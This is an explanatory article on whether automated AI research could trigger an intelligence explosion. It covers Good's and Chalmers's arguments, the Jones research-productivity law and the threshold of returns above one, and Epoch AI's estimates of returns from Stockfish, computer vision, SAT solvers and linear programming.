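# Returns to research and the condition for an intelligence explosion

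## The feedback loop from AI to AI research

An intelligence explosion is hypothetical runaway progress in artificial intelligence, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Most technologies arguably feed into their own improvement, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and engineers have used computers to design computers for decades without causing an explosion. Whether AI's feedback loop leads to one depends on the loop's strength. Each round of research adds to the capacity for research but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. The balance between these effects depends on the returns to research, meaning how much progress a given increase in research effort produces.

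### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

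Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set this out as an argument with three premises: people will build human-level AI, this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The explosion depends on the last premise, which he called amplification and supported by induction. If a machine is more intelligent than its designers, it can design a better machine than any they could design, and so a better machine than itself. The next machine can do the same.

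Good's induction establishes that each machine is better than the one before, but the total improvement can still be small even if the series never ends. Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent better than its human designers, the second 5 per cent better than the first, the third 2.5 per cent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the human designers. Good took it for granted that designers improve at least as fast as designing gets harder.

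Chalmers supplied the missing premise in a later reply, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky framed the question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and sketched the arguments that different sides might make. A sceptic can point to the many problems in computer science where performance rises only with the logarithm of the computing work. If *w* units of work yield a gain of log(*w*), then reinvesting the gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is barely larger. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first gain is 6.908, and no amount of reinvestment lifts it past 6.915. A believer can answer from the fossil record that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo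 erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence need not require exponentially more effort.

Neither side had measured how hard software is to improve. Yudkowsky's evolutionary comparison, which he himself called incredibly oversimplified, is poor evidence on that question. The logarithm is also poor evidence, because it describes search problems rather than AI research.

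### Software and chips

Progress in AI comes from more computing power and better software. Developers get more computing power by spending more on chips or by buying better ones. Software here means everything in an AI system except the chips: the algorithms, the architecture of the neural network, the training methods, the selection of data and the programs built around a model, such as those that let it use a web browser.

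Software can improve faster than hardware because a better training method works on the chips already in the data centre, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured, sometimes in a factory that has yet to be built. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, holds the stock of chips fixed mainly to isolate the fastest loop. This also addresses a common objection. Sceptics often doubt that humans or machines could design and build chips quickly enough to sustain an explosion, but that wouldn't matter if software alone were enough. Forethought calls accelerating progress driven by software on a fixed stock of chips a software intelligence explosion.

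Companies would probably keep buying chips during an intelligence explosion, so real progress would be faster than the fixed-chip case implies, as Forethought acknowledges. But assuming fixed chips can also lead to overestimates of progress. Researchers made their past software discoveries while computing power was growing fast, and they used that power for experiments, so the historical record may overstate what software research can achieve without that growth.

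The feedback loop is complete only when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI systems can do every task in AI software research. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Before full automation, people still do part of the work, and their tasks can delay the rest.

### Efficiency gains and capability gains

Software progress takes two forms. An efficiency gain lets a system use less computing power to do roughly what an earlier one did. Forethought considers OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly an efficiency gain, because the new model performed similarly but was faster and cheaper. A capability gain lets a system do something that its predecessors did badly or could not do at all. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, turned programs that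 imitate internet text into usable assistants.

Efficiency is much easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match the text-prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. No comparable number exists for how much better ChatGPT was at conversation than the raw model it was built on.

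In practice the two forms overlap. A developer who halves the cost of training can keep the saving or spend it on a larger model, which can usually do more. Forethought describes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example of spending it on a larger model. To measure both forms on one scale, it counts a capability gain as a doubling of software if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. The scale measures the software level, *A*, which is how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do relative to a starting date. This convention is simple but hard to apply, because cognitive output has no agreed unit and it is not obvious that a machine that can solve a new kind of problem is equivalent to any number of machines that cannot.

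### Ideas that get harder to find

Some early versions of the explosion argument left out the rising difficulty of research. In a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AIs do the designing, each doubling halves the calendar time they need for the next one. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the infinite series ends after four years. Chalmers, who quotes the passage, calls this a "speed explosion" because the machines need only become faster, not cleverer. The weak point is the assumption that every doubling takes two years of work.

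Chip research has shown what economists call diminishing returns, meaning that each further gain takes more effort than the last. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

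In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of semiconductor researchers by dividing firms' research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, not the number actually employed. The result depends heavily on whose spending is included. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 8 on their most conservative count and by a factor of 26 on a broad one. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, fell by 6.8 per cent a year on the main count. Corn seed shows a similar pattern, with research effort rising 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yields grew no faster.

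Figures like these do not rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled some 21 times while yearly research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the one before. If the same increase applies in Yudkowsky's series, and speed keeps pace with density, each doubling makes the next one take 14 per cent more work but also doubles the work that the designers do in a year. The series still converges, after about 4.7 years instead of four. This is not a forecast for chips, because it leaves out the factories and everything else that does not speed up when the designers do. But it shows that progress need not slow down just because research is getting harder.

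Forethought similarly estimates that chip research still had large returns even as it got steadily harder. Historically, the cost of computing power halved about seven times each time cumulative research spending doubled. For graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times. Forethought warns that both figures may be somewhat too high.

### Three growth paths

Forethought illustrates the balance with a toy model. Identical AI systems do all the research, and each writes one "paper" a month, where a paper stands for a fixed step of progress. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many systems, so one system becomes two, then four, then eight. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers the next doubling needs.

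| Papers needed for successive doublings | Systems at work | Months per doubling | Growth path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | doubling times lengthen |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | doubling times stay constant |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | doubling times shorten |

Research gets harder in all three rows. When the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the growing workforce cannot keep up and progress slows, which Forethought calls a fizzle. When the number exactly doubles, the workforce keeps pace and growth is exponential. When it rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last.

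If each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the doubling times of 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on never add up to more than eight months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about seven and a half months, and the infinitely many that remain all fall within the following two weeks. Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate rises with its level in such a way that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. No real system would reach infinity, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much however good its software. As developers approach that limit, the returns to further research must fall towards zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the level of the first fully automated researchers, but nobody knows how far above it the limit lies.

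The constant path is not an explosion, although people easily mistake it for one. Yudkowsky introduced his question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each fission led on average to slightly more than one further fission. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reaction down. The reaction sustained itself, but it did not accelerate in the sense that matters here, because its doubling time stayed at two minutes. AI progress speeds up only if its doubling time shrinks, which is a more demanding condition than sustaining itself.

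Economists express such conditions in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If increasing the number of researchers by one per cent increases discoveries by half a per cent, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues use the concept to define self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI progress rises while human labour and computing power stay fixed. In their model, this happens when a one per cent rise in *A*, which they measure as training efficiency, increases the amount of improvement per month by more than one per cent, counting every route by which better software feeds back into research. If both rise by the same proportion, the growth rate stays constant.

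### What counts as an intelligence explosion

The term "intelligence explosion" has at least two meanings. Forethought uses it for a period of "very rapid and accelerating AI progress" that results in AI well beyond human level. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the case in which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". Chalmers noted in 2010 that people used the related word "singularity" loosely for any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences, and strictly for a divergence to infinity. His own use fell in between, referring to Good's recursive process whether or not it diverges.

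Growth can accelerate forever without diverging, that is, without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose that *A* starts above one and its growth rate equals its natural logarithm, so that d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln *A*. Every improvement then raises the growth rate, so the acceleration never ends. Yet *A* is finite on every date, because it grows as the exponential of an exponential. *A* diverges only if its doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite.

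Whether an intelligence explosion requires returns to research above some threshold therefore depends on the definition. In the strict sense it does, because a feedback loop that is too weak never produces a finite sum. An explosion in this sense can happen only in equations, since physical limits would stop it in the real world. In Forethought's sense, if the stock of chips is fixed and AI already does all the research, progress accelerates only when returns exceed a threshold, which is one in the simplest model. If the stock of chips is growing or automation is still spreading to new tasks, progress can accelerate for a time with returns below that threshold.

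Software progress can be fast without meeting the condition for an intelligence explosion. Forethought describes a fizzle in which software's first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought roughly guesses that this is similar to the yearly gain that leading AI systems were making in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

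## How the threshold follows from a model of research

The rule that progress accelerates when returns exceed one comes from an equation that economists use to describe invention. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain how a whole economy's productivity grows, and others have since applied it to particular technologies such as chips, crops and medicines. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, applies it to software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

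### The Jones law

The law gives the growth rate of the software level *A* at each moment in terms of *A* itself and research effort *R*, the combined input to research at that moment:

growth rate of *A* = θ · *A*^(−β) · *R*^λ

The growth rate is proportional, so a value of 0.1 per month means that *A* is rising at 10 per cent a month.

The exponent β measures how fast improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* divides its growth rate by the square root of two, about 1.4, so progress keeps slowing for a team of constant size. If β is zero, improvements don't get harder to find as software gets better.

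The exponent λ is the elasticity of current progress with respect to current effort. With λ at one, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists often expect a lower value because of "stepping on toes", their term for people who work at the same time duplicating each other's results and getting in each other's way. With λ at 0.5, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The remaining term, θ, is a constant whose value depends on the choice of units.

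Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that earlier growth models are special cases of the law. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero and λ is one, so a constant number of researchers keeps growth constant forever. The chip data of Bloom and colleagues don't fit that model, because an 18-fold rise in research effort did not make chip density grow any faster.

The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β. When people do the research and *R* grows at a steady rate, *A* can grow steadily only if *A*^β rises as fast as *R*^λ, so that the two terms cancel. This happens when *A* grows *r* times as fast as *R*. In the chip data, density doubled 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which puts *r* at about five.

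### Closing the loop

To apply the law to automated research, Epoch AI takes *A* to be the efficiency of AI systems at research, for example the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power *c*, then research effort is the stock multiplied by the efficiency:

*R* = *c* · *A*

Substituting this into the Jones law gives

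growth rate of *A* = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as *A* increases. A doubling of *A* doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the next improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal. Because *r* = λ/β, Epoch AI concludes that growth is hyperbolic "if and only if" *r* exceeds one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same condition for acceleration.

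In Romer's version of the law, β is zero, so any positive λ is larger and an explosion would be certain once AI did all the research. Disagreement about intelligence explosions is therefore partly disagreement about β, which economists had argued over for reasons unrelated to AI.

The size of a fixed computing stock affects how fast progress is, but not whether it accelerates. Doubling *c* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ at every level of *A*, so a developer with more chips would go through the same curve sooner. Similarly, a higher θ makes the first generation of AI researchers more productive and early progress faster, but whether progress then accelerates depends only on the exponents.

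Returns of exactly one would be a coincidence, and Epoch AI sets the case aside. Forethought agrees that it looks implausible but suggests that people's reactions could keep progress close to it. If governments and companies put up barriers whenever AI progress became alarmingly fast and removed them whenever it seemed too slow, growth might stay near a constant rate. Lockdowns had a similar effect in many countries, where imposing and lifting them as COVID cases rose and fell kept the reproductive number near one. Such a policy would change the amount of research but not the returns to it, so growth would stay constant only as long as the policy lasted.

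### The date at which the equation reaches infinity

The equation has an exact solution. Let *A* equal one at the moment of full automation, and let *g* be its growth rate at that moment. The equation is then

d*A*/d*t* = *g* · *A*^(1+λ−β)

Collecting the terms in *A* on one side and integrating from the start to time *t* gives

1 − *A*^(−(λ−β)) = (λ−β) · *g* · *t*

If λ is larger than β, the left side approaches one as *A* grows without limit. The right side reaches one at a definite time:

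*T* = 1 / ((λ−β) · *g*)

Suppose that software starts growing at 10 per cent a month and that λ − β is 0.5. Then *T* is 20 months. *A* rises 4-fold in the first 10 months, compared with 2.7-fold at a constant 10 per cent rate. It has risen 400-fold after 19 months and 40,000-fold three days before the end of the twentieth month. Most of the growth comes at the end, so the early part of the curve is easy to mistake for ordinary exponential growth.

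The date depends heavily on how far the returns are above the threshold. If λ − β is 0.05 instead of 0.5, *T* is 200 months, or nearly 17 years, and any of the model's assumptions could fail in that time.

When λ is smaller than β, the same solution shows that the growth rate of *A* falls but never reaches zero. With β − λ at 0.5 and the same starting growth rate of 10 per cent a month, *A* reaches 4 after 20 months and 36 after 100 months. This growth is polynomial, meaning that *A* rises as a fixed power of time.

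As *T* approaches, the equation requires *A* to double within a minute, then within a microsecond, which real computers cannot do. Forethought points out that signals travel through hardware at a limited speed, that software cannot improve faster than the hardware can implement the improvements, and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different algorithms. The equation must therefore stop holding before *T*. This makes *T* an upper bound on how long the equation can hold, but it does not determine how capable AI would be when the equation fails.

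### Two definitions of the returns

Forethought defines *r* as the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all the research ever done in the field. *A* is then proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power *r*. This definition does not use λ or β.

Multiplying both sides of the Jones law by *A*^β and adding up the progress over time shows how Forethought's rule fits with it. Erdil and colleagues show that the increase in *A*^β over any period is proportional to the sum of *R*^λ over that period. If λ = 1, this sum is the total research effort, so *A*^β rises linearly with cumulative effort. Once *A* is far above its starting level, it is roughly proportional to cumulative effort to the power 1/β. Forethought's rule is therefore the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = 1/*r*.

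With λ below one, the definitions still agree if research effort grows exponentially, as the number of AI researchers roughly has, but not if effort is constant. For example, if λ and β are both 0.5, λ/β is one, but a team of constant size doubles *A* twice each time its cumulative effort doubles. Estimates of *r* from a field where the workforce barely grew have to account for this difference.

Forethought's definition leads to a simple formula for how doubling times change. Doubling *A* once takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The work needed for each successive doubling rises by the same factor. Meanwhile the automated workforce has doubled, which halves the time that a given amount of work takes. Each doubling therefore takes

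2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

The toy model of AI systems writing papers follows this formula. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, 2^(1/*r*) is three, so *r* is about 0.63 and each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, *r* is about 1.7 and each doubling takes three-quarters as long. The toy model counts only the papers written since the previous doubling, whereas *r* counts all research to date. Forethought says the two methods give similar results. The results match exactly if the field starts with one earlier paper in the first case or four in the second.

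### What different returns would look like

To illustrate the formula, Forethought assumes that the first doubling of software after full automation takes one month. It chose one month mainly for convenience, and its conclusions don't depend on the figure.

In Forethought's example of a thirtyfold improvement that fizzles out, *r* is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling of the software requires 1.69 times as much research as the field has done in its entire history up to that point. AI researchers can manage this several times within a year only because there are so many of them at the start.

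When *r* is 3, each doubling requires new research equal to only 26 per cent of all previous research, and takes 63 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The table applies the formula to other values, assuming that λ is one and that the first doubling takes a month. The results depend heavily on the distance from the threshold.

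| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings in the first year | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5.5 | never |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 10 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | never |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 15 | 31 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | no limit | 9 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | no limit | 2.7 months |

Values of *r* just below and just above one both produce enormous gains in the first year, and their paths diverge completely only later. For someone worried about the first year, the difference between an *r* of 0.7 and one of 0.95 matters almost as much as whether *r* is above or below one. The initial speed also matters. Forethought considers a fizzle in which *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software would double about 30 times in the first year, compared with the roughly six doublings a year that Forethought attributes to leading AI systems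 in 2025 from software and hardware together. The first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, and the second would bring about a year and a half's worth.

These figures leave out stepping on toes. If λ is below one and *r* stays the same, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. Because λ only scales the exponent, it moves this ratio closer to one but never past it, so the threshold for *r* stays at one. Explosions become slower. With *r* at 3 and λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last instead of 63 per cent, and the equation reaches infinity after 4.8 months instead of 2.7. Fizzles become milder. With *r* at 0.7 and the same λ, the slowdown per doubling falls from 35 to 16 per cent.

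The words "at a given *r*" are essential because *r* is λ divided by β. If λ falls and β stays the same, *r* falls too, which can prevent an intelligence explosion.

### What "if and only if" assumes

Replacing *R* with *c* · *A* in the derivation is valid only if AI systems do all the research and doubling *A* doubles research effort. If people still did some of the work and *R* grew only as the square root of *A*, the exponent in the growth equation would be λ/2 − β, and acceleration would require an *r* above two. If better software raised research effort more than proportionally, the threshold would be below one.

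Forethought measures software, *A*, by its cognitive output, which makes the proportionality true by definition. If a researcher instead tracks a quantity that grows as the square of *A*, the estimated returns are twice as large and the threshold is two. An estimate of *r* can therefore be compared with the threshold of one only if the researcher measured software by the research it can do, or knows how to convert to that measure.

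The threshold of one also applies specifically to a loop in which software improves software on fixed chips. Erdil and colleagues give an example from growth theory with a lower threshold. In their example, an economy produces output from technology *A* and capital *K*, and one per cent more capital raises output by α per cent. Part of the output becomes new capital, and research effort depends on capital. Steady growth then requires *r* + α to equal one, and growth is hyperbolic when the sum is larger. If α is 0.4, an *r* above 0.6 is enough for hyperbolic growth, because growing output funds more research. Epoch AI calls the assumption of fixed compute conservative for a similar reason.

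The simple model's assumption that thinking is the only input to research works in the opposite direction, because AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Epoch AI writes that the model overstates the case for an explosion if better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need. In its simulation, Forethought holds computing power for experiments constant and lets only cognitive labour grow with the software level, so the relevant *r* is the return to additional thinking without additional experiments.

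Finally, λ and β have to stay constant while *A* changes by many orders of magnitude. Both could shift at the moment of full automation, when the workforce changes from people to copies of a program. Forethought expects less stepping on toes among AI systems, because they can duplicate themselves after agreeing on a plan and can share information in ways people cannot. That would raise λ, and with it *r*, above what human research suggests. But *r* has to fall eventually as software approaches the limits of the hardware. If *r* starts above one and later drops below it, progress speeds up until *r* reaches one and then slows down. How much *A* grows before then depends on how quickly *r* falls.

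### Why the law might have this form

Even with constant exponents, the threshold depends on *A* being a power of cumulative effort, and Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so later ideas take more effort. A typical idea improves software by some percentage, so a steady stream of ideas produces exponential growth. Given both, it is natural to expect each doubling of cumulative effort to yield a fixed number of doublings of software, though that number need not be one.

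A simplified example shows how such a relationship can arise. Suppose a field contains many independent problems, and as many take 10 to 100 days to solve as take 100 to 1,000, and so on. Researchers who solve the easiest problems first will solve about the same number of new ones each time their cumulative effort rises tenfold. If that number is ten and each solution improves software by 20 per cent, a tenfold rise in effort improves software 6.2-fold, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.8. If each solution improves software by 30 per cent, the gain is 13.8-fold and *r* is 1.1.

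In this example, the number of solved problems rises only with the logarithm of effort, which is the pattern Yudkowsky's sceptic relied on. An explosion is still possible because the gains multiply rather than add. But a modest change in the value of a typical idea is enough to move *r* across the threshold, so theory alone cannot settle whether *r* is above or below it.

The evidence for the form is mostly indirect. In many industries, including aerospace and shipbuilding, costs fall by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But it concerns production rather than research, and much of it probably reflects workers and firms learning on the job. Evidence closer to research is that the effort put into technology and income per person have both grown exponentially over the long run, with effort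 growing faster. In AI, the efficiency of image recognition systems and language models has grown roughly exponentially alongside the number of researchers and their funding.

The Jones law implies that exponentially growing inputs eventually lead to exponentially growing efficiency, and Erdil and colleagues recommend the law wherever this pattern is expected. Observing the pattern is a weak test of the law, however, because two quantities that each grow at a steady rate will always look as if one were a power of the other, even if something else drives them both. The law's crucial prediction is about what happens when research effort suddenly grows much faster than before, and smooth historical trends contain few such episodes.

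Forethought considers the power law substantially more plausible than the main alternatives, but acknowledges that the pattern could be an artefact. It lists the law's form among the assumptions that, if mistaken, could most plausibly overturn its analysis. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate's data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. They see experiments as the best way to get better evidence.

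Erdil and colleagues found that historical data are often not enough to establish even that measured research effort matters. They compared the law with a version in which λ is zero, so that efficiency improves at its own pace whatever researchers do. They report that the law may not fit the data significantly better than this version, whichever measure of research input is used. For US productivity, a standard statistical test could not reject a λ of zero. Hardly anyone believes that research has no effect on productivity, so the result mainly shows how little can be learned about λ and β from these data. If λ were zero for AI software, *r* would also be zero, and automating the research would not speed up progress.

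## Epoch's estimates from chess engines, solvers and image recognition

AI systems do not yet do all the research in any field, so researchers can only measure the returns to human research. They compare how fast a kind of software became more efficient with how fast the human effort behind it grew. In 2024 Erdil and colleagues, all then at Epoch AI, estimated *r* this way for five kinds of software, and several later studies build on their work.

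### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimate assumes the steady state of the Jones law, in which *A* grows *r* times as fast as *R*. For example, linear programming software finds the best plan that satisfies a list of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule that reaches every shop. Between 1998 and 2018 it became about nine times as efficient, or 11 per cent more efficient each year. Erdil and colleagues divided this rate by the growth rate of the number of people publishing on the subject and got an *r* of 1.51, which implies that the number of people publishing grew by about 7 per cent a year.

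They call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations, though Cunningham and colleagues still used the same ratio in 2026. It is reliable when both growth rates have been steady for a long time. In a young field, easy improvements are still plentiful, so efficiency can grow for years faster than the growth in effort could sustain. Dividing the growth rates then overestimates *r*.

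A better method is to fit the law to a field's whole history. The law has three unknown constants, θ, λ and β, so a researcher needs to know *A* on at least four dates and the research effort between those dates. Because real progress is uneven, Erdil and colleagues add random fluctuations to the law and find the constants that make the observed history most probable. Few kinds of software have good enough records for this.

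### The Stockfish study

Stockfish, a free chess program and one of the strongest in the world, is an exception. Its developers propose changes, known as patches, and a network of computers called Fishtest tests whether each patch helps. The records are public and cover both the program's progress and the work that went into it.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. The developers estimate how many points each new version gains. Points are not a measure of efficiency, but a chess program also gets stronger when it has more time to think, and the developers have measured by how much. Erdil and colleagues use that relationship to convert a gain of Δ*E* points into an equivalent increase in computing power:

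efficiency factor = exp(Δ*E* / 143)

On this scale, a gain of 99 points is equivalent to doubling the computer's speed, and a gain of 198 points to quadrupling it. The formula assumes that doubling the speed adds the same number of points at every level of strength. If doubling the speed adds fewer points to a stronger program, the formula understates later progress, and the estimate of *r* is too low.

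Epoch measures research effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completes per day, and compares this daily record with 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 onward.

Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the naive method gives an *r* of 2.4. Fitting the law to the full record gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so *r* is 0.825, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.83. At that value, 23 per cent annual growth in testing could sustain only about 19 per cent annual growth in efficiency. In the fitted model, the rest of the observed growth comes from early improvements that were easier to find and from lucky jumps. The largest jump came in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

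The standard error of the estimate is 0.15. Erdil and colleagues obtained it by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and measuring how much *r* varied. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

0.825 ± 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.53 to 1.12

The interval includes one, so the study does not rule out returns above the threshold. If the true value were exactly one, an estimate this low or lower would occur about one time in eight.

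Taken at face value, the Stockfish figures imply that progress would slow only very gradually if AI research had the same λ and β and AI systems did all of it. Each doubling of the software level would take about 6 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 months, compared with ten months at a constant rate.

The Stockfish data also pass a test that the data on US productivity failed. Erdil and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort makes no difference, with a p-value of 0.004. They then fitted two versions of the law to the first 80 per cent of the record, one with λ free to vary and one with λ set to zero, and used each to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version with λ free to vary, which they consider only a slight advantage.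 These results also do not prove that testing caused the progress, because developers may test more when the program is improving quickly. Correcting for this would require something that changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, and they found no good candidate.

### Four estimates from a single growth rate each

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate over a period of years. Two are kinds of AI. For computer vision, which includes image recognition, the study measures the computation needed to train a system to a given performance. For reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it measures how much experience the system needs. The other two are linear programming and SAT solvers. A SAT solver works out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. The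 study measures research effort by counting the authors who published on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Ratio of growth rates | Median *r* | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
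| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above one. Epoch AI does not describe any of them as significantly above one, although the entire 90 per cent interval for SAT solvers is. That interval deserves little weight because it relies on a two-year doubling time that nobody had measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another study's finding that better algorithms had improved SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware had. Forethought later started from the vision estimate, and Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models.

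The medians and intervals come from Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior describing how plausible each value is before seeing the data, then updates it on the evidence. Here Epoch estimates four unknowns (θ, λ, β and the size of the random fluctuations) from a single growth rate, so the prior strongly influences the result.

Erdil and colleagues chose a deliberately vague prior, in which λ and β each have a median of one and a 90 per cent range from 0.08 to 12.7. The prior for *r* therefore also has a median of one, with a range from 0.027 to 37.5, so before any data *r* is as likely to be above the threshold as below it. A single growth rate narrows this range. For vision, the top of the interval is three times the bottom, compared with about 1,400 times in the prior. The probability that *r* exceeds one rises from 50 per cent to between 75 and 95 per cent for vision and for reinforcement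 learning, but only to a little over half for linear programming.

The researchers also needed a prior for how fast efficiency was growing at the start of each period. They centred it on the steady-state rate, *r* times the growth in authors, because efficiency and effort have grown together in many fields. This builds the naive method's main assumption into the prior, and Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the choice affects the results considerably. In all four fields the median estimate of *r* lies between one, where the prior for *r* is centred, and the simple ratio of growth rates. The Bayesian estimates are thus close to naive estimates pulled towards one, and their main advantage is that they come with a range of uncertainty.

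That range is still too narrow, because it assumes that the Jones law holds in each field and that authors are the right measure of effort. With one growth rate per field, nobody can check whether the law fits. The individual exponents are also very uncertain. For vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so the estimate barely constrains how quickly progress would accelerate if *r* were above one.

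### Comparison with the US economy

Economists have more data on the economy as a whole, and its returns to research look much lower. Their usual measure of *A* is total factor productivity, which rises when an economy produces more from the same labour and capital. Assuming that λ is one, Bloom and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the United States. Erdil and colleagues refitted the law to the same data and got about 0.25. The naive method gives about 0.27, since productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.2 per cent.

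In the steady state, research effort has to rise 16-fold to double productivity if *r* is 0.25, but only 2.3-fold to double Stockfish's efficiency if the estimate for that program is right.

The economy-wide figure is less solid than 67 years of data might suggest, because productivity and the estimated number of researchers rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it very hard to distinguish λ from β, though their ratio can still be estimated. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating the two separately. In six of their 100 resampled datasets, the best-fitting λ was negative, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Without those six, the median *r* is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056.

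They also doubt that the data measure the right effort. Bloom and colleagues based their count of researchers on spending on intellectual property, which may leave out much of what raises productivity. The low figure for the economy is therefore weak evidence about software. But it does show that returns near or above one are not typical of all research, and that results from one field may not apply to another.

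### From these fields to AI research

An error in the estimated growth of research effort changes the estimate of *r*. In vision, the ratio of growth rates is 1.45, so *r* would fall to 1 if effort actually grew 45 per cent faster than the author count, and rise to 2.9 if effort grew half as fast as the author count.

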